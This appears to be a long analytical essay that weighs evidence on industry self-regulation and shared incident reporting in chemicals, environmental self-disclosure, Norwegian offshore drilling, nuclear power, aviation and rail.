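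The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions nearly in half over the decade, but the improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members and hardly at all among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention toward the firms outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification, but it did not address how the program had worked in the 1990s.

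Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, the economists whose two studies Sabel and colleagues cite, dealt with self-selection by using instrumental variables. The method needs a factor that makes a company more likely to join but affects its pollution only through membership. Researchers can then test whether the part of membership explained by that factor is associated with more or less pollution. For their pollution study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the characteristics of a company's other plants. In a second version, they used whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its line of business.

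In a study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the program, while the average plant cut its pollution by 4 percent a year. That increase is open to doubt, because firms that joined a lobby early may have had more pollution to defend. Still, two teams used different methods, and neither found that members cut pollution faster.

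In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in helping the program achieve its promise. Later data are less favorable. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared member plants before and after certification with other chemical plants between 1995 and 2010. They qualify their results by noting that members' emissions stayed higher than non-members' throughout, and that certification made no statistically significant difference to how fast members' emissions fell relative to non-members'.

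### Fewer accidents at dirtier plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result in a study of accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, again from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital, which employers must report by law.

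In the raw figures, members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members. But firms with more dangerous plants may be more likely to join, so the study used the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument for membership. Federal rules already forced firms to cut those pollutants, so a firm with a high share could keep the program's pollution pledge at little extra cost and enjoy the publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that burns off or absorbs vapors does not prevent falls or excess pressure in vessels.

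With this correction, membership cut accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 member plants, or 69 percent. It cut accidents involving a process failure or a violation related to the program's codes by 5.75 per 100 plants.

These figures are less reliable than their size might suggest. Both are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant. They are also inconsistent with each other. The model implies that without the program, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants each year, but 6.70 of the narrower kind, which is a subset of the total. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents, but perhaps far fewer than 69 percent of them.

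Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to costs and savings to explain why the program made plants safer but no cleaner. A firm that prevents accidents saves on liability and insurance, and it can often prevent them just by getting senior managers to focus on safety. The program did this well, since chief executives signed annual reports on their firms' safety and faced pressure from their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually takes new equipment, which brings the firm little financial return where no law restricts the release. If this is right, firms that pool incident reports will act faster on problems that managers can fix by focusing on them than on problems that require capital spending.

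Measurement may also explain part of the contrast. Firms report their own emissions, whereas deaths are hard to overlook. If Responsible Care led its members to measure their releases more carefully, their reported pollution would have risen even if their plants got no dirtier. King and Lenox note a similar problem, that members may have looked dirty in 1990 because they reported more cautiously or more accurately than other firms.

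### One firm's accident and its rivals' shares

The chemical companies founded Responsible Care in the belief that one firm's disaster harms them all. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested that belief using share prices. For each of 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, they measured how much other firms' share prices differed from their expected value over the following five days, using a sample of 735 firms with chemical operations. They excluded Bhopal as too extreme, along with accidents that coincided with other company news.

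Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after that. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1 percent on average over the whole period. In the years between Bhopal and Responsible Care, a competitor's accident could therefore hurt a firm about as much as an accident of its own normally would.

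This is the best evidence that reputational interdependence exists and that a crisis can multiply it. The timing is less certain than it appears from the figures, because only about 4 percent of the observations come from before Bhopal and the later recovery might mean that investors had started to forget. Barnett and King tested whether forgetting explained the recovery by adding the time since Bhopal to their model, and found no significant effect.

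Barnett and King also found that once the program existed, an accident at a member company did less damage to other firms, whether or not those firms were members. But members got no extra protection from accidents elsewhere. They paid for a benefit that the whole industry shared, and the economic models predict that such free riding should end these programs. Barnett and King leave open why it didn't end this one. Large companies may have pressed their suppliers to take part, but the evidence for that is a few anecdotes.

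The study suggests that the program worked by reassuring people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and after an accident it could quickly put emergency crews in touch with experts on the chemical involved. The study did not measure this communication directly. If this explanation is right, it weakens the hope that a shared reputation will lead to better conduct, because investors were reassured while members made no special progress on pollution. An industry that has repaired its reputation also has less reason to keep circulating bad news.

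Barnett and King excluded 15 accidents in which nobody was hurt, because these were too minor to move even the share price of the company responsible. Investors may therefore not punish a firm much for admitting to a near miss or another failure that injured no one, though regulators and lawyers may be less lenient.

### Firms that report their own violations

The EPA's Audit Policy has offered firms a partial safe harbor since 1995. One part of an EPA fine punishes the firm, and the other recovers whatever it saved by breaking the rule. The agency waives the whole punitive part if the firm finds a violation through a regular audit, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused, or might cause, serious harm.

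By October 1999 about 670 organizations had used the policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA called its use widespread. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared 137 self-reported cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA had brought in the ordinary way.

Failures to report something or keep a record made up 91.5 percent of the self-reported violations, compared with 17 percent of those the EPA found itself. The average proposed fine, before any discount, was $5,674 per self-reported violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and about $527,000 in cases that went to court. The telephone company GTE alone disclosed 600 violations. In 511 of them it had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and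 in the other 89 it lacked a spill prevention plan for diesel fuel. A few large cases like this one dominate the total, but the pattern holds if one counts only the first violation in each case.

Part of the explanation may lie in the discount. Let x be the punitive share of the fine and p the chance that the EPA would have discovered the violation anyway. A firm that reports still pays the other part of the fine, so reporting saves it money only if

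x > 1 − p.

For GTE's batteries, 98 percent of the fine was punitive, so reporting made financial sense as long as the chance of discovery was above 2 percent. A company that has put off buying expensive pollution equipment might find that only half its fine is punitive, so reporting would make financial sense only if it thought discovery was more likely than not. The discount is therefore worth least to the firms that saved the most by breaking the rules.

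Pfaff and Sanchirico consider other explanations that they could not test. Admitting to an illegal discharge can help private plaintiffs sue, whereas admitting to a corrected paperwork lapse usually can't. Paperwork violations may also be cheaper to find. A firm might also report many small violations to keep EPA inspectors away from a large one. The policy's rules matter too, because a program that excludes violations involving serious harm will receive few reports of them.

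Even trivial disclosures can help a regulator judge the firm that makes them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators treated self-reporting as a sign of good internal policing and shifted enforcement away from the firms that did it. These firms later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter treatment. Some may have been about to improve anyway, but that hardly matters to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, who needs disclosures only to predict good conduct, not to cause it.

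On average, facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But when Toffel and Short divided the facilities by past record in the 2008 version of the study, they found strong evidence of improvement among those with clean histories and none among those with a record of problems. A regulator that rewards every discloser alike will therefore relax its scrutiny of some firms that haven't changed, and make the decoy strategy worthwhile.

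### Six years of planning

Self-selection is less of a worry when the law gives firms no choice, as with state planning laws. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants in the 14 states that had adopted such laws with plants elsewhere, just over 31,000 in all. The laws cut toxic releases by 30 percent for six years.

A plant can shrink its reported releases by polluting less or by using so little of a chemical that it falls below the reporting threshold. Bennear therefore also examined whether plants in these states reported fewer chemicals and whether they took more steps to prevent pollution. The states had still chosen to pass the laws, however, and may have been putting pressure on their factories in other ways.

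The fading effect fits the view of Sabel and colleagues that firms stop once they have made the easy savings. However, plants in other states may have made the same improvements a few years later, which would have closed the gap between the states even if no one had stopped trying. In that case, the planning laws would still have been useful because they brought the savings forward, but the fading effect would be weak evidence about whether incident reporting could have kept the improvement going.

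### Do weaker firms stay away?

None of these studies measured a firm's ability to find and correct its own hazards. They used rough substitutes: size, pollution relative to similar companies, and past compliance. A firm that pollutes more than similar companies may be able to correct its hazards but unwilling to do so.

Poor performers were more likely than others to join Responsible Care, which at face value contradicts the claim that less capable firms stay away. The largest companies joined too. If size indicates capability, this is some evidence against the claim that capable firms prefer to build their own systems.

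But Sabel and colleagues expect weaker firms to resist exposing their vulnerabilities, and Responsible Care did not require them to do so in the 1990s. Firms graded themselves, and a weak firm could point to the same badge as its best competitor. The expectation is consistent with the finding if weak firms join programs that hide their weaknesses and resist programs that reveal them. The introduction of outside certification partly tests this. If auditors had frightened the dirtier firms away, members' emissions should have moved closer to everyone else's, but Vidovic and colleagues found that they remained higher. Outside audits may therefore not be enough to drive weak firms out. However, showing an auditor a management system is much less painful than showing competitors one's failures, and none of these studies observed firms that had to show their failures to competitors.

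According to the EPA's records, many firms came forward, but mostly to report bad paperwork. Weak firms may likewise join a reporting pool but contribute nothing useful, and an organizer who counts only members or reports would not notice.

### More danger or more candor

Counting reports is a poor way to judge safety. The number of reports equals the number of incidents, times the share that firms notice, times the share of those that they report. Suppose an industry has 100 incidents a year, notices half of them and reports a fifth of what it notices. The regulator receives 10 reports. Better monitoring then raises the share noticed to 80 percent, a safe harbor raises the share reported to 50 percent, and the number of incidents falls to 75. The regulator now receives 30 reports, three times as many as before, although incidents have fallen by a quarter.

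The chemical industry's own figures show how hard this can be to untangle. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) put members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants 2 percent higher than in 2017, and noted that 14 percent more facilities were reporting them. Emissions per reporting facility had therefore fallen by about 11 percent. Whether the air got any cleaner depends on how much the additional facilities had been emitting before they began to report. (The American Chemistry Council gave a 6 percent reduction since 2017 in its 2025 edition.)

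A regulator can tell whether a rise in reports reflects more danger or more candor only by comparing the reports with something that firms don't control. Deaths and hospital admissions, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted, are one such check, but they are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. Random inspections are better. If inspectors keep finding incidents that firms have already reported, the rise probably reflects candor. If they keep finding unreported ones, the rise is hard to interpret. A regulator that rewards disclosure with fewer inspections, as Toffel and Short found American regulators doing, loses some of this check as the reports start to arrive.

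## The Norwegian offshore case

Since 2002, drilling managers from rival oil companies in Norway have described their companies' failures to one another at meetings organized by their trade association. None of the American studies observed competitors doing this. Sabel and colleagues, however, chose Norway because its oil industry developed under one dominant state company, which makes the later shift toward looser collaboration between operators and suppliers easy to see.

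The main organizations have changed their names since the 2015 draft. The regulator, then the Petroleum Safety Authority, is now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil). The trade association, then Norwegian Oil and Gas, is now Offshore Norge. The dominant company, then Statoil, is now Equinor.

### A regulator that approves nothing

In the 1970s, Norwegian officials told offshore companies what equipment to use and inspected it with checklists. Two accidents discredited this approach: a blowout on the Ekofisk Bravo platform in 1977 and the 1980 capsizing of the Alexander Kielland, a floating accommodation rig, which killed 123 people. *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations* (Forseth and Rosness, 2018) dates the new system to 1985. The regulator now sets functional requirements, which describe what equipment must be able to do. Each company decides how to meet them and monitors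 its own compliance.

The operator, the company that runs a field, is liable whatever it decides. Even if it follows the official guidelines, it must keep looking for better solutions and make sure its contractors comply too. The regulator issues only an "acknowledgement of compliance", not an operating permit. It also refuses to endorse any technical solution, since companies might then feel protected and stop looking for a better one.

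The regulator enforces the rules mostly by talking to companies. It can issue orders, halt work and impose fines, but it seldom does. It publishes its accident investigations, which gives it some power over a company's reputation, and its staff told Forseth and Rosness that they take great care not to abuse this power. One officer described the meetings with companies as a ritual in which "no one gives away everything about themselves". An official at the ministry wondered whether this approach would stand the test if a serious accident happened.

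### Counting what nearly went wrong

In the late 1990s Norwegian unions claimed that offshore safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while managers claimed that it had never been better. The regulator began a project in 1999 to settle the matter and has published risk indicators every year since 2001. According to Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, both sides quickly accepted the figures. Vinnem is hardly neutral, having helped to develop the method and coordinate the reports for the first decade, but the indicators have lasted.

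Companies supply the data, partly because they must and partly by choice. The regulator counts events that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second, loss of control over a well, and ships on a collision course. To calculate an index, it weights each event by the number of deaths expected from an event of that severity on that type of installation, then divides the total by the hours worked. One severe event can therefore raise the index in a year when the number of events falls.

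The regulator also looks for hazards itself. Production wells should have two barriers between the well and the surrounding rock. In 2006 the regulator surveyed seven operators and found that 18 percent of these double barriers were impaired. A well with one weak barrier can keep producing without any event that someone would think to report, so the regulator might have taken a long time to learn this from incident reports. It added a traffic-light rating of wells to the yearly indicators, from green for two working barriers to red for two impaired ones.

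### Snorre A and Gullfaks C

Sabel and colleagues think that Norway's good safety record was misleading. In November 2004, the Snorre A platform had a potentially disastrous incident. In May 2010, about a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, gas flowed into a well at the Gullfaks C platform. According to the draft, only a favorable wind, which dispersed the gas, prevented a catastrophe.

The two near misses had very similar causes. In both, information did not reach the people who needed it, either inside the operating company or between the company and its suppliers. After Snorre A, the regulator demanded improvements only intermittently and did not help companies develop the ability to make them. Sabel and colleagues believe these demands contributed to a series of flawed reforms that caused further confusion and new risks. They also cite a study of Gullfaks C that the regulator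 sponsored. The study, by the Stavanger research institute IRIS, criticized the regulator and Statoil's managers for failing to establish routines for solving organizational problems that both considered pressing.

This fits the theory of uncertainty less well than it might seem. By 2010 the regulator and the company both knew that poor coordination could cause a disaster, because it nearly had, but neither knew how to improve coordination. They would have learned little about that from more incident reports, unless the reports had come from companies that had solved the same problem.

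The regulator was badly placed to find such companies because it dealt with each large operator separately. Contractors and specialist suppliers did much of the work, so an operator often couldn't correct a fault by itself before the regulator's deadline. The regulator also put most of its effort into calculations that companies made before starting work, based on how often each part had failed. Those calculations left out organizational mistakes such as the ones at Snorre A and Gullfaks C.

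### Where the leaks came from

Gas and oil leaks are the best example of what Norwegian companies could learn from pooled reports. The industry began recording leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second in 1996, and their frequency peaked in 2000. Between 2003 and 2008, the association classified the causes from accident reports, while the regulator traced many leaks to poorly trained workers and introduced courses on handling valves and flanges. Leaks became less frequent during these projects and then more frequent again.

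In 2011 the association and the main operators started a deeper investigation of the 33 leaks from 2008 to 2012 for which the company concerned had written a thorough report. Equipment failure caused about 20 percent of them and manual interventions about 60 percent. Surprisingly, in 59 percent of the faulty interventions, someone had made the mistake while preparing the job, for instance by relying on a manufacturer's drawing that no longer matched the installed equipment. Only 27 percent went wrong during the work itself.

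A single company would have struggled to find this pattern in its own few leaks. The numbers are still small, though: 60 percent of 33 leaks is about 20, and the finding about preparation rests on roughly a dozen cases. The selection may also have exaggerated that finding, because a company that investigates thoroughly is more likely to trace a leak back to the planning stage than one that stops once it has identified the worker who opened the wrong valve.

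The project led to a common guideline on best practice and a standard questionnaire for investigating leaks. The regulator referred to the guideline material, which gave it some official weight, but companies didn't have to use the questionnaire or look for root causes.

Leaks fell from around 40 a year just after 2000 to a low of six in 2012. The earlier projects, the training courses and the publicity from the yearly indicators may each have contributed, but nobody has separated their effects. The second project had barely begun by 2012, so it cannot account for the whole decline.

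### What managers share and what companies release

The Drilling Managers Forum began in 2002 with managers from 13 operating companies. Other groups formed around it, including the Well Integrity Forum, which followed the 2006 survey, and the Well Incident Task Force, which includes the contractors that own the rigs. They focus mainly on well control incidents, such as a sudden flow of gas or fluid into a well from the surrounding rock.

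*Brønnkontrollhendelser* (Rørhuus, 2021), a presentation for the association, describes how the system works. A company summarizes an incident on a standard form that covers the plan, the events, their causes and the lessons. The managers discuss it in their forum, and the task force reviews it. The association sends an anonymized version to an international group of well experts. The task force then chooses the most instructive incidents, challenges the operator concerned to turn each one into a public case, and helps to write it.

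These public cases, called "Sharing to be better", contain much more than an ordinary safety notice. They often include instrument readings from the critical moments and questions about whether readers would have reached the same conclusion as the crew. In one typical sequence, a worker on the platform asks a geologist on shore for a number needed in a calculation. The geologist, distracted, tells the worker to look it up in a table, and the worker picks the wrong value. *Well control focus and training*, a presentation by the rig contractor Odfjell Drilling, lists the cases among the materials that drill crews work through with the operator and service companies.

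Few incidents get this treatment. The task force produced 19 cases between 2010 and 2020, and Offshore Norge's *Sharing to be better* page lists 23. The Norwegian shelf had 15 well control incidents in 2025 alone. Most of what companies tell each other therefore stays in the meetings. Svanes (2015), in a presentation also called *Brønnkontrollhendelser*, had already said that members shared every well control incident with the task force but only some on the open website.

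Sabel and colleagues found that companies were divided internally. Individual managers were often quite willing to discuss incidents and solve problems together, but their employers worried about reputation and about revealing details of management systems they considered proprietary. Even companies that let their managers attend might not decide until the last moment how much of an incident the association could publish.

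The association could do little about this because it had no power to compel its members. A company could attend every meeting and read every case without changing anything.

Keeping most reports within the meetings is a sensible response to these worries. In the economic models' terms, it lowers the cost of reporting that comes from lawsuits, customers and bad publicity. But it can't protect a company from competitors who attend, and outsiders can't check whether the discussion was frank. The meetings also covered other business. *Sharing to be better* (Samuelsen, 2017) shows a September 2016 agenda that allotted ten minutes of a four-and-a-half-hour meeting to well incidents, although it also set aside time for safety alerts and other well control problems.

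### Shell's system and the shared rig

Sabel and colleagues considered Shell's internal system, Learning from Incidents, more rigorous than the association's shared system because its steps were better connected. Shell could count on the relevant people taking part, and its investigations led to discussions at other facilities with similar risks. In the association's system, the process broke down after publication because no one was required to hold those discussions.

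The difference arose mainly because Shell can instruct its employees, while an association has no such authority over its members. The draft compares only procedures. It includes no accident figures for Shell and no count of the remedies other facilities adopted, so we can't tell from it whether the more rigorous system prevented more accidents.

Five smaller operators found another way to make sharing worthwhile. In 2009 they formed the West Alpha Consortium to drill 17 wells over three years with the same rig and a single service supplier. They put a rig worker in the onshore planning office and kept a register of lessons that passed from one operator to the next. Each operator had a reason to care what went wrong on the previous well, because the same crew and equipment would drill its own.

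The formation of this consortium suggests that small firms don't always fear exposing their weaknesses, though smaller firms aren't necessarily less capable, and the consortium's leader was the British multinational BG Group. The consortium drilled Norway's fastest exploration well and worked for more than 1,000 days without an injury that caused anyone to miss work. This injury record is weak evidence about the risk of disasters because, as Sabel and colleagues point out, BP's Texas City refinery had a very low injury rate before the 2005 fire that killed 15 people.

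### What one country can prove

The 2015 draft has no methods section. Sabel and colleagues mention an interview and a meeting they attended, and otherwise rely mostly on official reports, presentations and earlier research. They don't say how many people they interviewed, which companies kept their managers away, or how many incidents companies refused to release. By comparison, Forseth and Rosness draw on interviews with 105 people from the ministry, the regulator and several kinds of company, and report how many came from each.

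The draft is therefore good evidence that the forums existed and that some companies had reservations, but poor evidence of how common those reservations were or whether weaker companies had more of them. It also can't show that the forums made anyone safer. That would require comparing companies that joined with companies that stayed out, or wells before and after a lesson reached them.

Norway is also an unusual place to test the argument, with strong unions and a regulator that most companies seem to trust. Langøy and Braut (2022), in *A Novel Model for Risk Regulations*, argue that functional requirements work best where firms have good intentions, enough expertise and a trusting relationship with the regulator. Where trust is low, they expect prescriptive rules to work better. Their evidence is thin, because they surveyed only 31 industry insiders and used a general index of legal certainty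 as a proxy for trust. But the suggestion is plausible, and if it is right, copying the Norwegian forums won't work in a country without something like Norwegian labor relations.

### From 2015 to 2026

The yearly indicators show a large improvement that ended more than a decade ago. Havtil (2026) counted 32 near misses in 2025 that could have caused a major accident (the regulator's press release gives 34), down from a peak of 120 in 2002. The number has been roughly stable since 2013. There were five leaks above the threshold, about as many as in 2012. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in 2025, to its highest level since 2015, although the safety-critical part fell somewhat.

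Vinnem links the stall to the fall in oil prices, after which suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts on worse terms. He also reports two untested hypotheses from Rolf Bye about reputation. Equinor may have become so dominant that it has less to lose than other companies from a poor safety record, and an industry that expects to wind down may worry less about the long-term consequences of neglecting safety. Both hypotheses suggest that firms cooperate to protect a shared reputation only while they need it.

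Missing reports remain a problem even where the law requires reporting. Companies have had to report well control incidents during well maintenance since 2012. According to Offshore Energy's *PSA Norway*, the regulator at first received no such reports and didn't believe that there had been no incidents. Smaaskjær (2025), the elected chair of the association's drilling forum, was still calling for an investigation of whether companies reported these incidents properly. Havtil also noted that it had not received the standard form for 60 percent of the 208 offshore injuries in 2025, including 12 serious ones. It found these injuries while checking its data.

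In the regulator's 2025 survey, offshore employees said they felt less pressure than before not to report incidents that might "mess up the statistics". About a quarter of the workforce responded.

The forums still exist, but they meet less often. Managers discussed well control incidents every month as recently as 2021, but Smaaskjær's presentation lists four meetings a year for each of the two main groups. The task force now aims to produce one public case a year. Smaaskjær also described a proposal to remove some shallow gas and water flows from the lowest severity class, though companies would still have to report them. There is a decent argument for the change, because drillers make small pilot holes partly to find such gas before it can do harm. However, shallow incidents made up 9 of the 17 well control incidents in 2024, so the change could lower the yearly count even if no well became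 safer.

A serious incident in September 2025 showed that a company's own account can be incomplete. Workers on the rig Deepsea Bollsta were permanently plugging a well in Equinor's Troll field. When they cut through a steel pipe 160 meters below the seabed, water and about 930 kilograms of gas rushed onto the rig. One of the 114 people aboard suffered minor injuries. Badly calibrated equipment had failed to detect gas trapped behind the pipe.

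Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident* reports that an Equinor executive said all safety barriers had functioned as intended. Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident* reports that the regulator's investigators identified 12 breaches of the rules, including missing well barriers during the cut. The two accounts may partly concern different barriers. Gas detectors shut off possible sources of ignition, and the crew closed the valve at the top of the well in 71 seconds, but those measures worked only after the gas had escaped. An engineer elsewhere would still learn much more from the regulator's account, but the operator writes the association's public cases.

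Like most of the faulty interventions in the leak project, this one went wrong during preparation. At least two of the association's public cases already dealt with plugging wells. Their titles don't show whether they described the same mistake, and there is no public record of whether Equinor's planners had used them.

Equinor promised to share its findings with its suppliers, and the regulator ordered it to propose corrections by September 17, 2026. The order applied only to Equinor. Other companies that plug old wells can read the regulator's report and decide whether to check their equipment.

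Follow-up worked the same way in 2015. Sabel and colleagues argued then that the regulator could make participation in the forums compulsory without a new law, by treating it as part of the safety management system that every company must already have. Neither the regulator's recent reports nor the association's presentations mention such a requirement, and Smaaskjær described the task force's members as "selected" companies. The regulator has moved a little toward supervising the industry as a whole. *Past Regulation Experiences vs. Contemporary Challenges in Resource-Based Industries and Technologies?* (Hagen, Engen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the regulator got the best results when it examined the same topic at several companies over time. Norway's National Audit Office has questioned whether supervisory methods need to improve.

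Sabel and colleagues expected half-measures like the Norwegian forums to lead to stronger measures, because each would reveal enough to prompt the next step. More than a decade later, the forums are still voluntary and no duty to respond has followed. But they added that such steps often come only after another catastrophe, and Norway has had no rig disaster on the scale of the Alexander Kielland since 1980.

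## Reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, rail, food and American offshore drilling

American nuclear utilities set up a forum after an accident in 1979. It has lasted, and it has much more power over its members than Norway's offshore forums have. Airlines, railroads, food companies, chemical plants and drillers in the Gulf of Mexico have tried or considered other versions of the idea, with very different results.

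### Nuclear utilities that grade each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict federal ones. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company operating a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to the institute continuously.

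Joseph Rees, who published the main study of INPO in 1994, described the utilities as "hostages of each other", because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster examined INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, describes INPO's inspections. A team of about 20 people visits each site every two years. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two more on site, and write up their findings. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

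Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain why on the spot. Very little of this is shared outside the meeting. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant, and members agree not to use them for commercial advantage. Membership does not exempt utilities from federal law, however. If INPO learns of a defect that a utility should have reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), INPO must make sure it is reported.

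Utilities also face financial pressure. They insure their plants through a mutual company they own together, which sees INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its coverage. This resembles the charge that Gordon and colleagues proposed as a remedy for free riding. INPO can also suspend a member, though by 2007 it had never needed to.

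In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year, but by 2007 most had none. According to INPO's figures, workers' collective radiation dose fell to a seventh of its earlier level over the same period. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving none for comparison, and federal regulation also tightened after Three Mile Island.

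### What it took to change Peach Bottom

The commission treats the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as the case that established INPO's authority. According to the commission, INPO's repeated warnings prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and several top executives at its owner, Philadelphia Electric, eventually lost their jobs.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, gave a less flattering history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. A company executive forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO had warned the company about declining performance in December 1984. A year later it gave the Peach Bottom plant a 5, its lowest grade. The commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year.

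The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant on March 31, 1987, after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, had hired General Electric engineers to make its operators more professional. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's managers about the sleeping first and went to the NRC when that failed.

The company still resisted. In October 1987 its chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when the company had just reorganized. In December another executive strongly opposed letting INPO read the company's internal investigation. The INPO manager who finally saw it found an allegation that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. Pate then asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

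Confidential pressure from other utilities therefore failed for more than two years. It began to work after the regulator closed the plant and INPO brought in outsiders with money or legal power. The case also partly supports Sabel and colleagues' claim that less capable firms resist exposure, although Philadelphia Electric resisted without leaving the system.

Rees himself doubted that secrecy was essential to INPO. Etienne (2015), in *Making sense of inter-organizational 'safe spaces' in business regulation*, summarizes his view that INPO's authority over its members and the norms they came to share mattered more.

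### Aviation reports that bypass the airline

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets individuals such as pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. They attribute the system's success to the legal protections, NASA's independence and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

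Another advantage is that no airline has to agree to take part. A crew like United's in 1974 can now send its warning directly to NASA. The government can also grant the main protection by itself, because it is waiving a penalty that it imposes.

That leaves the employee exposed to the employer. The Aviation Safety Action Program addresses this at participating airlines. A committee with one representative each from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews employees' reports and decides by consensus how to respond, for instance by retraining a pilot or changing a procedure. If the committee can't agree on a report that involves a possible violation, the FAA's representative decides.

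Under this arrangement, the airline learns about mistakes its managers would otherwise miss, the union wins protection for its members, and the FAA can influence the remedy. If the airline and the union deadlock, the FAA decides without them, which discourages both from holding out. But the program needs a union or something like it, and a regulator that both sides trust to stay lenient.

Airlines can report their own violations through a separate FAA program and receive lighter treatment. Evidence from other industries suggests caution about extending such protection from individuals to companies. Etienne notes that studies of protected reporting by employees are mostly favorable, while studies of self-reporting by companies have often found that they game the system and carefully manage what they disclose. A company's lawyers can work out which violations are worth reporting, whereas a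 pilot who reports misreading a chart usually wants to keep flying.

Researchers rarely know what share of incidents a reporting system captures, but a study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA received reports of about 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Overlapping channels helped, since air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. The figure is probably close to the best any system could achieve, because people have little reason to hide a bird strike, which is seldom anyone's fault.

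Accident figures are weaker evidence about reporting. Airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although they were flying at least ten times as much. Better aircraft and prescriptive rules, such as the order to install ground proximity warnings, explain part of the decline. The FAA's closeness to the companies it regulates has also led to serious failures.

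### Railroads that pledged and stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) copied the aviation system. Its Confidential Close Call Reporting System began as a trial in 2007, and NASA runs it. Employees can report unsafe events and conditions without being disciplined, as long as no one was hurt, no hazardous material escaped and they didn't break the law deliberately. A team of workers, managers and an FRA inspector then looks for causes and remedies.

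Unlike ASRS, the rail system can't rely on the government alone to waive punishment, because much of the punishment a railroad worker fears comes from the employer. NASA tells employees that the FRA, the railroad and its unions have to negotiate the terms for each site. A railroad can therefore keep its workers out of the system by not signing. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined.

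On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The largest freight railroads, known as Class I railroads, had long stayed out of the reporting system. Within a month, their trade association promised the transportation secretary that all seven would join, as Vantuono, in *AAR*, reported. (A merger soon reduced them to six.)

Norfolk Southern began a trial in 2024 for some workers in Atlanta, Elkhart and Roanoke, and BNSF also ran a partial trial. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) set up a working group to settle the other railroads' objections, but closed it in March 2025 after two years, telling members that they had "reached an impasse". Air Freight News' *CSX joins FRA close call reporting system* had carried an announcement that CSX was joining too. Yet as of August 24, 2026, Norfolk Southern's trial was the only Class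 I entry in the FRA's *Participating Railroads*. The list had 21 entries, so the pledge seems to have brought no growth, though the 2022 count may have defined a participant differently.

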